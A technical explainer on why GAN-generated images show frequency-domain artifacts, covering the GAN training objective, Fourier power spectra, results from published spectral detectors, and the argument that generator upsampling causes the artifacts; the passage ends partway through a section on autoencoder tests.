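# Frequency-domain artifacts in GAN images as blind spots of the discriminator

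## How a GAN's discriminator judges images, and how to read an image's frequencies

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other to produce images. The generator turns random numbers (or, in some designs, a source image) into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output. Frequency-domain artifacts are errors that remain in the generated images after this training. The images look right, but their balance of coarse and fine detail differs systematically from that of photographs, enough that very simple classifiers can detect them. Researchers have disagreed about why training against the discriminator does not remove these errors.

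### The training game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with an analogy: the generator is like a gang of counterfeiters, the discriminator is like the police, and each side's progress forces the other to improve. Formally, the generator $G$ maps a vector $z$ of random numbers to an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ maps an image $x$ to a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Both play for one quantity:

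$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when real images score near 1, and the second is high when generated images score near 0. A discriminator that gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1 achieves $V\approx-0.21$, while one that gives every image 0.5 achieves $V=-\log 4\approx-1.39$. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. Only the second term depends on the generator, so the generator's loss is $\log(1-D(G(z)))$.

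That loss works badly early in training, when the generator's images are easy to reject. $D(G(z))$ is then close to zero, and small changes to the generator hardly change the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which keeps the same end point but gives much stronger gradients early on. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, describe this "non-saturating" version as the usual objective, often combined with a penalty on large discriminator gradients at real images to stabilize training.

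Training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of real images and a batch of random vectors and moves the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises $V$. Then it draws new random vectors and moves the generator's weights a small step. The original algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one in their experiments, which requires the least computation.

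In this basic form of the game, the generator never receives a real image. Its only training signal is a gradient, which gives, for each pixel of a generated image, the direction and amount of change that would raise the discriminator's score. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, writes the generator's update as the product of the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the image and the effect of the generator's weights on the image. If that slope is zero in some direction, such as toward slightly less fine grain, the generator gets no signal to change in that direction, however wrong its grain is.

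### What the theory promises

Suppose the generator stands still and the discriminator learns as well as anything could. Take one image $x$, and write $a$ for its probability density among real images and $b$ for its density among generated ones. If the discriminator's output at $x$ is $y$, the image contributes $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ to $V$. The derivative $a/y-b/(1-y)$ is zero at $y=a/(a+b)$, so the best possible discriminator is

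$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The discriminator should output 0.75 for an image that is three times as likely to come from the real set as from the generator. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, in which case $D^*(x)=\tfrac12$ everywhere.

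At this equilibrium, the discriminator can only guess, because every feature a classifier could measure, including an image's spectrum, has the same distribution in real and generated images. No other classifier could beat chance either.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point, but under strong assumptions: both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator step, and each generator step updates the distribution $p_{\text{gen}}$ directly rather than through network weights. The formula for $D^*$ also requires both distributions to have densities, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) states.

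Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. A single discriminator step does not reach an optimum, and a generator with a fixed architecture can express only a limited family of distributions, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) points out that gradient descent on such a game may fail to converge and finds only local equilibria, where neither network can improve by making a small change. It is also doubtful that the image distributions have densities. Shirvani describes a proof by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues that real and generated images lie on different thin surfaces in the space of all possible images, with almost no overlap, so a nearly perfect discriminator exists.

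A working GAN is unlikely to reach the equilibrium, so a sufficiently elaborate classifier should find something wrong with its images. But crude classifiers find it too, and this needs explaining. The discriminator is a large network trained only to find differences between real and generated images, and the generator is trained to remove the ones the discriminator finds. A detector is a classifier trained separately, after the generator is finished. A blind spot is a difference that a detector picks up but that persists through training against the discriminator. The term doesn't specify the cause, which may lie in the discriminator, the generator or the signal that passes between them.

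The losses of a GAN's two networks do not show how good its images are, so researchers usually compare GANs by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. A network already trained to recognize objects turns real and generated images into numerical features. FID is the distance between the two sets of features, computed from their means and covariances, and a lower FID is better.

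### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies from place to place in an image. Two greyscale images, each 256 pixels square, can have the same average brightness but very different frequencies. If the brightness rises slowly from black at the left edge to white at the right, the image consists mostly of very low frequencies. If single black and white pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the image contains the highest frequency that the grid can hold, and from across a room it looks like plain grey.

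In ordinary pictures, low frequencies are enough to approximate areas where neighbouring pixels have similar values, while sudden changes such as edges need high frequencies (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*). In a picture of a tree, for example, the trunk is mostly low-frequency and the leaves are high-frequency (adapted from *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, 2025).

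The discrete Fourier transform splits an image into waves. For a grey image $I$ of $H$ by $W$ pixels, $N=HW$ in all, it is a sum over every pixel position $(x,y)$, counted from zero:

$$\hat I[k,l]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}e^{-2\pi i\,(kx/H\,+\,ly/W)}\,I[x,y]$$

Each coefficient $\hat I[k,l]$ measures how well the image matches a wave that completes $k$ cycles along one axis and $l$ along the other. It is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle, the phase, gives the wave's position. The coefficient at $k=l=0$ is the average brightness. The power spectrum is the squared magnitude, $S[k,l]=|\hat I[k,l]|^2$. If black is 0 and white is 1, the checkerboard has only two nonzero coefficients, the average and the wave at $k=H/2$, $l=W/2$, both of magnitude one half.

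The finest wave a pixel grid can hold along an axis has one cycle per two pixels, because each cycle needs a light half and a dark half. This limit is the Nyquist frequency, which course slides from Brown University (2020) define more generally as half the sampling rate. An image 1024 pixels wide can hold at most 512 cycles across its width.

A pattern sampled too coarsely appears as a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. Keeping only every second pixel of the checkerboard in both directions leaves pixels that are either all black or all white, so the highest frequency becomes the lowest. The standard remedy, described in course slides from the University of Washington, is to blur the image before discarding pixels.

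### The reduced spectrum and the shape of natural images

A full power spectrum is itself a two-dimensional picture, and thousands of them are awkward to compare. Most of the work on GAN artifacts therefore averages the power over all directions at each distance from zero frequency. Schwarz and colleagues define this reduced spectrum as an integral over all directions, which on a pixel grid comes down to the average over a ring of coefficients:

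$$\tilde S(r)=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{(k,l)\in R_r}S[k,l],\qquad r=2\sqrt{\frac{k^2+l^2}{H^2+W^2}}$$

Here $k$ and $l$ are measured from zero frequency, $R_r$ is the ring of coefficients at a distance of about $r$, and $n_r$ is the number of coefficients in that ring. The result is a single curve, with coarse structure on the left and fine detail on the right. The averaging discards both phase and direction, so a surplus of horizontal waves can offset a shortage of vertical ones. Frank and colleagues keep both dimensions and draw a heat map, using the closely related cosine transform. Low frequencies are at the top left of their plots and high ones at the bottom right.

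Published curves are not always comparable because papers use different frequency limits and averaging methods. In the formula above, $r=1$ is the corner of the spectrum, which corresponds to the diagonal checkerboard. Schwarz and colleagues call this the Nyquist frequency of a square image. The limit along a single axis is $r\approx0.71$, and beyond it only diagonal waves contribute. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, stop their curves at the axis limit and integrate over all directions without dividing by $2\pi$ to get an average. Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, extend their curves to the corner but average the magnitude instead of its square, which halves every slope on a logarithmic plot.

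In photographs, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency. Television engineers noticed this in the 1950s, and vision researchers established it for natural scenes in the late 1980s, according to *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images*, which gives the exponent as $2-\eta$, with a small $\eta$ that varies with the type of image. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to $-2$ over more than a tenfold range of frequency, measured on 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels. When Daniel Ruderman reduced a set of greyscale photographs to pure black and white, $\eta$ barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20, according to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. One explanation, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) also credits to Ruderman, is that scenes are collages of independent objects whose sizes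 follow a power law.

The highest frequencies are therefore very faint. In an image 1024 pixels wide, a wave of 512 cycles has, by this rule, about 260,000 times less power than a wave of one cycle, which is why the plots use logarithmic scales. There are many more waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so their combined power is less negligible than the power of any one of them. The rule is only approximate near the highest frequencies. In high-resolution photographs of faces, Dzanic and colleagues found that the magnitude above $r=0.75$ at first fell about as $1/r^4$, far more steeply than the rule predicts, and then levelled off.

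### How the two networks change an image's size

A generator turns a short list of numbers into a full image in stages. A typical design first forms a grid of perhaps 4 by 4 positions, then repeatedly doubles its width and height; eight doublings produce a 1024 by 1024 grid. Convolutions follow each enlargement, or upsampling. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values they overlap and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains the operation in detail.

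When an image is enlarged, most of the new positions fall between old ones and have no value, according to MIT CSAIL course notes on image scaling in general. Zero insertion fills these gaps with zeros, so the row 2, 6, 4 becomes 2, 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, and then applies a learned filter. Transposed convolution, used in many early GANs, amounts to this. Interpolation fills the gaps using neighbouring values. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies them, giving 2, 2, 6, 6, 4, 4, and bilinear interpolation averages them, so the row begins 2, 4, 6, 5, 4. ProGAN and StyleGAN, two later and widely studied generators, interpolate and then apply an ordinary convolution.

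The discriminator works in the opposite direction from the generator, reducing a full image to one number and shrinking its grids by downsampling. Pooling replaces each small patch with its average or maximum. Strided convolution moves the filter two positions at a time. Dumoulin and Visin note that this is the same as computing every output and keeping every second one. DCGAN, an influential early convolutional design, used strided convolutions in the discriminator and transposed convolutions in the generator so that both networks could learn how to resize.

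Resizing a grid changes the range of frequencies it can hold. Doubling a grid doubles its Nyquist frequency, but the small grid held nothing in the new upper half of the range, so whatever appears there comes from the rule for filling gaps and the filters that follow. Halving a grid removes the upper half, and any pattern there that no filter has blurred away turns into a false lower frequency. The discriminator can still detect fine detail if it learns suitable filters in training. For example, a filter that responds to a checkerboard can record the pattern's strength before the pixels are removed.

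## What simple classifiers detect in GAN images

Between late 2018 and 2020, several research groups trained detectors on the output of finished generators and found that even crude detectors could tell generated images from photographs. Researchers who disagree about the cause of the artifacts accept these results. The results support three separate claims: generated images differ from real ones in their average spectrum, a classifier can recognize a single generated image, and a detector trained on one generator works on others. Each claim needs its own evidence, because averaging 10,000 spectra can reveal a pattern too faint to find in any one image, and a detector can learn artifacts that only one generator produces.

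### Differences in the average spectrum

The first reports came from image forensics, where investigators identify a camera by the faint, constant noise pattern of its sensor. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for a similar pattern in GAN images. They ran each image through a denoising filter and subtracted the result from the original, which left a residual $R_i$. They assumed that every residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint $F$ and random noise, so that the average

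$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

approaches $F$ as the noise cancels out. They tried this on CycleGAN, a network that translates images of one kind into another (here oranges into apples), and on a ProGAN trained to generate kitchens. With 512 images from each, the averages settled into two different, almost periodic patterns. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), by Ning Yu and colleagues, had reported a month earlier that GANs leave stable and distinct fingerprints.

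A pattern that repeats regularly across the pixels appears in the Fourier transform as isolated peaks. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, showed such peaks in the spectrum of a generated face. The peaks lay at one quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height, where a pattern repeating every four pixels would put them. Zhang and colleagues attributed them to the generator's two upsampling steps.

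Frank and colleagues averaged the cosine-transform spectra of 10,000 images at a time. Faces generated by StyleGAN had too much power at high frequencies, and a grid of bright points covered the whole spectrum. To check whether this was specific to StyleGAN, they examined dog pictures that four GANs (BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN) had produced for a 2019 competition. The grid often appeared in these spectra too. StyleGAN's spectrum was closest to that of the real dog photographs, but its coefficients were still too high along the top and left edges of the plot, where the waves run purely horizontally or vertically.

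The overall slope of the spectrum also differs between real and generated images, and *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) lists this separately from the peaks. Dzanic and colleagues also measured generated faces 1024 pixels wide in the top quarter of the frequency range, where the spectrum of real faces at first follows about $1/r^4$. For most of the generators, the exponent was below 1, so the curve was nearly flat. StyleGAN2 seemed to be an exception, but its curve also flattened when they started the measurement at a higher frequency.

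Generated images can have too much or too little fine detail, depending on the generator. Durall and colleagues found too much high-frequency power in images from four GANs that used transposed convolutions, but too little in a collection of high-resolution generated faces. Dzanic and colleagues also found that the amount of high-frequency content varied between generators, but that the spectrum's slope was consistently too shallow.

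In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) subtracted a blurred copy from each image before averaging the spectra, to make faint patterns easier to see. Most generators showed regular dots or lines, but ProGAN and BigGAN showed few. This disagrees with the results of Frank and colleagues, who examined both networks among their four. The two groups used different trained copies and computed the spectra differently, which may explain the disagreement.

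### Classifying single images

Marra and colleagues tested whether their averaged fingerprints could be matched to individual images. They correlated the residuals of new images with the fingerprint of the GAN that made them and with that of the other GAN. The correlation with the right fingerprint was higher in 99.0% of random pairings for CycleGAN and 99.8% for ProGAN. This test identifies which of two GANs made an image. The later studies classified images as real or generated, some of them using very little information.

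Dzanic and colleagues used the least. They computed the reduced spectrum $c(r)$ of each greyscale image and fitted a curve to the part above $r=0.75$:

$$c(r)\approx b_1\left(\frac{r}{0.75}\right)^{b_2}$$

The first parameter, $b_1$, is the magnitude at the start of this range, and $b_2$ is the slope. By the corner of the spectrum, the magnitude falls to about 32% of its starting value if $b_2=-4$, but only to 87% if $b_2=-0.5$. The classifier plots each image as a point $(b_1,b_2)$, finds the five nearest points among its labelled training images and takes the majority label. Other simple classifiers, such as support vector machines, did about equally well.

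The real images were 1024-pixel photographs of faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). The generated faces came from ProGAN, StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and two autoencoder-based models, VQ-VAE2 and ALAE. On uncompressed images, the classifier's overall accuracy was 99.2%. Its accuracy on individual generators ranged from 97.4% for ProGAN to 99.9% for StyleGAN.

The paper's abstract pairs the 99.2% with "as few as 8 training examples", but the 8 applies only to VQ-VAE2, which is not a GAN and for which few high-resolution images existed. For each GAN, the classifier had 900 test images and 100 training images, which is still a very small training set for image classification.

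Durall and colleagues kept the whole reduced spectrum, a list of a few hundred numbers, and gave it to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points. They tested it on three collections:

| Collection | Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faces-HQ, 1024 pixels | faces from two public websites | 100% |
| CelebA, 128 pixels | four GANs that they trained themselves | 100% |
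| FaceForensics++, about 80 pixels | faces swapped into video | 85% per frame, 90% per video |

Accuracy on Faces-HQ and CelebA stayed at 100% with only 20 images, 16 of them used for training. If the other four were the whole test set, that result is weak evidence by itself, but the runs with 1,000 and 2,000 images are more convincing. Even k-means, which clusters points without using labels, separated real from generated faces with 82% accuracy on Faces-HQ and 96% on CelebA.

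Half of the real photographs in Faces-HQ had already been processed by neural networks. They come from CelebA-HQ, a collection that the developers of ProGAN made for their own experiments. According to *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), the paper that introduced ProGAN, they passed each photograph through one network that removed compression artifacts and another, trained adversarially, that enlarged it four times. They then kept the 30,000 images that scored best on a measure that favours a broad and nearly symmetric power spectrum. These "real" images therefore carry the traces of a generator-like network and of a selection by spectrum. Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, left CelebA-HQ out of their tests because of the network's traces.

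One of the figures from Dzanic and colleagues is harder to interpret because they compared faces from a high-resolution ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ with photographs from FFHQ. Part of the difference they found may therefore reflect differences between the two photo collections. Frank and colleagues avoided this problem because their StyleGAN was trained on the same FFHQ photographs they used as real images.

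Frank and colleagues used ridge regression, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of its input values and learns the weights with a penalty on large ones. They trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated faces and tested it on 5,000 of each. It was right 75.78% of the time when given the pixels and made no errors when given the cosine-transform coefficients. People trying to pick out the StyleGAN faces on a public website were reportedly right no more than about 75% of the time.

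Although this classifier is simple in form, it has a weight for every coefficient, which means more than a million weights for a 1024×1024 image. The cosine transform alone doesn't explain the improvement, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any weighted sum of raw coefficients is also a weighted sum of pixels. The improvement must come from the two steps Frank and colleagues applied after the transform. They took the logarithm of the coefficients, which measures how strong a wave is regardless of its sign, and then rescaled every coefficient to the same variance, which gives the faint high frequencies as much influence as the strong low ones.

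Networks given only pixels can also tell real images from GAN images, if they are not restricted to weighted sums. Frank and colleagues trained a small convolutional network of about 170,000 parameters to decide whether a 128-pixel bedroom picture was real or came from one of four GANs. It was right 98.95% of the time on pixels and 99.64% on frequency coefficients. With a fifth of the training images, its accuracy dropped to 85.82% on pixels but only to 99.14% on coefficients. A network therefore needs more examples to learn the difference from pixels than from coefficients.

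### Transfer to unseen generators

All the detectors described so far were trained and tested on images from the same generators. Zhang and colleagues first tested a more modest kind of transfer, from one subject to another. They trained a classifier on one of 14 categories of CycleGAN images at a time. The classifier was ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version received pixels, and the other received the logarithm of the Fourier spectrum without its phase.

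When trained on horses, the pixel version averaged 81.2% over all 14 categories and the spectrum version averaged 92.9%. The spectrum version did better for 11 of the 14 training categories. The exceptions were apples, oranges and building facades, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the original photographs in these categories had been heavily compressed and contained little high-frequency detail. However, almost every spectrum classifier trained on another category scored near 50% on satellite images, which is no better than guessing.

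Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers without any CycleGAN images. Their simulator, AutoGAN, trains a generator with CycleGAN's structure to reproduce the photographs it is given. The output looks like the input but carries traces of the network. A spectrum classifier trained only on horse photographs and their reconstructions averaged 94.0% on CycleGAN images, compared with 65.3% for the pixel version. The results depended heavily on the choice of photographs, and with oranges the spectrum classifier averaged 52.2%.

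The spectrum classifier trained on CycleGAN recognized every test image from StarGAN, a network that alters faces, while the pixel classifier scored 65.1%. On GauGAN, which turns a labelled sketch into a scene, the spectrum classifier scored 50.3%. StarGAN's generator closely resembles CycleGAN's, with two transposed convolutions, whereas GauGAN's has five nearest-neighbour steps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their classifier generalizes to generators with a similar structure.

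Wang and colleagues obtained much broader transfer. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-34, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half made by 20 ProGANs, each trained on a different kind of object. They tested it on images from 11 generators, including ProGAN. For some versions of the classifier, they randomly blurred and compressed the training images so that it could not rely on traces that such processing destroys.

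Their main score was average precision, which depends on how well a classifier ranks the images from most to least suspicious. It is 100% if every generated image ranks above every real one, and about 50% for random guessing when there are equal numbers of both. Wang and colleagues also ran the classifiers of Zhang and colleagues on the same test images:

| Test images | Wang, plain training | Wang, blur and compression in training | Zhang, pixels | Zhang, spectrum |
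|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProGAN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 51.4 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 55.1 | 79.6 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| StarGAN | 100.0 | 95.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 79.9 | 70.8 |
| Mean of all 11 generators | 90.1 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 73.2 |

The scores on ProGAN in the Wang columns and on CycleGAN in the Zhang columns do not measure transfer, because those classifiers were trained on images from the same generators. Outside CycleGAN and its close relative StarGAN, the spectrum classifier transferred unevenly, and its performance on ProGAN and StyleGAN was close to chance. The network trained on ProGAN transferred well to most other generators. A version trained with less blurring and compression also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues first wrote their paper.

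These scores show that images from different generators have something in common, but not that it is the spectral slope or the grid. The ResNet-50 takes pixels as input and can use any feature it finds in them. It recognized ProGAN images perfectly although their average spectrum showed few peaks, and it still did so when Wang and colleagues blurred the test images. They took this as a sign that the artifacts may lie in several frequency bands, not just the highest.

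*[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Frank and Holz, 2021) reimplemented the experiment and confirmed its main trends. Frank and Holz also trained a ResNet-50 on cosine-transform coefficients. With eight kinds of objects in the training set and no blurring or compression, this network reached a mean average precision of 76.1%, against 91.2% for the pixel network. The comparison somewhat favours the pixel network, which was pretrained on ImageNet, while the other was trained from scratch. The source of the training images also matters. With two kinds of objects and plain training, a detector trained on StyleGAN2 images averaged 76.2% across the test generators, while one trained on ProGAN images averaged 86.4%.

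A detector that usually scores fake images higher than real ones can still misclassify many of them, because the threshold that works for one generator may be wrong for another. With the threshold learned on ProGAN, the detector of Wang and colleagues classified 70.2% of BigGAN test images correctly, while the best possible threshold would have given 81.1%. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested the same design with a different set of real photographs and measured 59.2% accuracy on BigGAN. When they allowed 5% of real images to be labeled fake, it detected only 45.2% of the BigGAN images. A variant that did not shrink the image in its first layers was more than 90% accurate on every generator they tried.

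### Compression and resizing

Most images on the web have been compressed, resized or both, and each tends to damage the evidence that spectral detectors use. JPEG compression saves space partly by storing high frequencies less precisely, since viewers hardly notice the loss. In experiments by Dzanic and colleagues, compression at a JPEG quality setting of 95, which is barely visible, reduced overall accuracy on 1024-pixel faces from 99.2% to 94.4%. At a setting of 85, accuracy was 83.9%, little better than calling every image generated. That would apparently have scored about 83%, because the test gave equal weight to five sets of generated images and one set of real images. Accuracy on single generators ranged from 65.9% to 99.6%, and was highest for VQ-VAE2 because its images had so little high-frequency content to lose.

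Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop. When they compressed the test images at random quality settings, the accuracy of the spectrum classifier trained on horses fell from 92.9% to 48.1%. Random resizing reduced it to 74.8%. Retraining on processed images raised accuracy to 89.3% on compressed images and 97.3% on resized ones. By their description, they processed only the generated images, so the retrained classifier may have learned to recognize the resizing itself, which could explain why its accuracy on resized images exceeded the original 92.9%.

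Retraining also helped when Frank and colleagues altered about half of all images, real and generated. Their small network, trained on coefficients from unaltered images, fell to 71.86% accuracy with compression and 61.42% with blur. Training on altered images raised these figures to 94.83% and 93.61%. Much of the evidence therefore survives moderate processing, but a detector has to be trained on processed images to recognize it reliably.

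Shrinking an image does more lasting damage because it removes the highest frequencies. Gragnaniello and colleagues called the effect of halving the width and height "catastrophic", even for detectors trained with blurring and compression. Wang and colleagues saw a milder decline when they tested faces from a public website, which were JPEG files 1024 pixels wide. Their detector classified 83.6% correctly when they cropped the center of each image, and 74.9% when they first shrank the image to 256 pixels. Cropping alone does little harm because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. When Dzanic and colleagues cropped their uncompressed faces to 768 pixels, accuracy was still 98.5%.

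### A small classifier against a large discriminator

The discriminator receives the generator's images before anyone has compressed or shrunk them, which is when simple detectors work best. Later processing therefore cannot explain why the errors are there.

The discriminator is also much larger than most of these detectors. ProGAN's discriminator for 1024-pixel faces has 23.1 million parameters, and its first three convolutions process the image at full resolution. The classifier of Dzanic and colleagues reduces the same kind of image to two numbers and compares them with those of a few hundred labelled examples.

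A detector and a discriminator have different tasks, since the discriminator trains against a generator that keeps changing. A detector's success also doesn't prove that the discriminator missed the error. Wang and colleagues noted that no GAN architecture of the time reached the equilibrium of the training game and that "the generator never wins against the discriminator". At the end of training, the discriminator could usually still tell real images from generated ones, and it may have been using the spectrum.

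It is puzzling that training did not remove this difference between real and generated images. The discriminator had millions of parameters, yet a classifier with a handful of parameters could detect the difference in a single image.

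## The case that the generator's upsampling causes the artifacts

One explanation is that the generator's upsampling introduces errors into the spectrum and the filters that follow are too small to remove them, so the errors persist whatever gradient the discriminator supplies. Schwarz and colleagues noted in 2021 that most work on the subject favored this explanation. The argument is based on the mathematics of enlarging a grid, and much of the evidence comes from networks without a discriminator.

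### Checkerboards and uneven overlap

The argument was first made about a visible flaw. In 2016, many generated images had a faint checkerboard pattern, which was clearest where the colors were strong. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to transposed convolution, which multiplies a small filter by each value in a small grid and adds each result to a patch of a larger grid. The patches overlap unevenly if the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring patches.

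When a transposed convolution with a stride of 2 applies a filter of three ones to a row of ones, each input value contributes to three outputs and shares one with each neighbouring input. Away from the edges, the output is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on. In two dimensions, the patterns along the two axes multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

Training can in principle cancel this. At stride 2, a filter with weights ½, 1, ½ turns a row of ones into another row of ones, except at the edges. Outputs at even positions use every second weight and outputs at odd positions use the rest, so a flat input gives a flat output only if the two sets of weights have the same sum. A filter of width 4 overlaps evenly, but its weights $a,b,c,d$ must still satisfy $a+c=b+d$, and nothing in the architecture enforces this. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap also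 produced checkerboards, though milder ones. They attributed the link between checkerboards and strong colors to the bias, a learned constant that a layer adds to its output. A network can produce the average color from the bias alone, while unusual colors depend more on the transposed convolutions.

Their best evidence came from untrained generators with random weights. A generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers already produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used transposed convolution, only the two-pixel pattern appeared. A generator that used nearest-neighbour interpolation followed by ordinary convolution showed no checkerboard before or after training. Replacing transposed convolutions in this way also removed checkerboards from networks that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, which are not GANs.

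The article also contains evidence that the discriminator can contribute to the artifacts. Backpropagating through a strided convolution involves a transposed convolution, so the gradients that train the generator can also have a checkerboard pattern. Odena and colleagues tested this with a generator that had no tendency for or against such patterns. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong two-pixel artifacts, while one with an ordinary first layer led to very mild ones.

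Interpolation removed the visible checkerboard, and later generators such as ProGAN and StyleGAN adopted it. Their images still had the wrong spectrum, which uneven overlap cannot explain.

### Why zero insertion fills the upper half of the spectrum

A more general account starts from the Fourier transform. Let $x$ be a row of $N$ values with the transform

$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,kn/N}$$

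which omits the factor $1/N$ used earlier. Zero insertion produces a row $x'$ of $2N$ values, with $x'(2n)=x(n)$ and zeros in between. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so

$$X'(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k(2n)/(2N)}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,kn/N}$$

For $k<N$, this is $X(k)$. Raising $k$ by $N$ multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi i n}$, which equals 1, so $X'(k+N)=X(k)$. The longer row's spectrum therefore consists of two copies of the old spectrum. Zhang and colleagues gave this proof.

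A row of two values is enough to see the effect:

| Row | Operation | Transform |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | none | 4, 2 |
| 3, 0, 1, 0 | zero insertion | 4, 2, 4, 2 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | nearest-neighbour copying | 8, 2−2i, 0, 2+2i |

In a row of four values, the third Fourier coefficient corresponds to the Nyquist frequency. It is 4 after zero insertion, the same as the coefficient for the average, and 0 after copying.

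Copying a neighbour is the same as inserting zeros and then applying the filter (1, 1). Convolution multiplies transforms, and this filter's transform at the Nyquist frequency is $1-1=0$, so it cancels the copy of the average there. The condition for avoiding checkerboards, $a+c=b+d$, is equivalent to $a-b+c-d=0$, so a filter that meets it also has a transform of zero at the Nyquist frequency.

A second doubling repeats these copies, so the average appears at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the spectrum. This accounts for the bright spots that Zhang and colleagues found in a generated face. The average is often large inside a network because layers add biases and many replace negative values with zero (ReLU). *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nonzero average produces an audible tone when the same operations upsample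 audio.

### Why a small filter repairs the copy badly

The copy has the wrong shape as well as the wrong strength. Suppose that a row of 512 values follows the rule for photographs, so that the magnitude of each wave falls as $1/f$, and enlarge the row to 1,024 values. The low half of the spectrum now appears in the high half as a mirror image. The table compares three waves in the high half with what the rule would give there, in thousandths of the magnitude of the one-cycle wave:

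| Cycles across the row | $1/f$ rule | Zero insertion | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 384 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 448 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 511 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

After zero insertion, the next filter has to reduce the wave of 511 cycles by a factor of about 500, but the wave of 384 cycles by a factor of only three. Bilinear interpolation has the opposite fault of leaving almost nothing near the Nyquist frequency. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2019) treats both kinds of interpolation as zero insertion followed by a fixed smoothing filter, and likewise argues that they strongly bias a network towards smooth images.

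Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a learned filter doesn't have to smooth, and a narrow one has few ways to do so. A symmetric filter with three weights $(a,b,a)$ multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by $b+2a\cos(2\pi f)$. To cancel the copy of the average at $f=\tfrac12$, it needs $b=2a$. That makes it the bilinear filter, apart from overall scale, so it can't be adjusted further to correct the rest of the upper half of the spectrum. Wider filters and additional layers allow more adjustment. A real generator also combines many channels and applies nonlinear operations between its filters, so this calculation shows why the repair is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

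### Tests on autoencoders and audio networks

Durall and colleagues tested upsampling in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder halved a photograph's width and height, then restored them with a single upsampling step. It had no discriminator and learned only from the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstruction. The output had far too much power at high frequencies when the upsampling step used transposed convolution, but too little when it used interpolation, which made the image look blurred.

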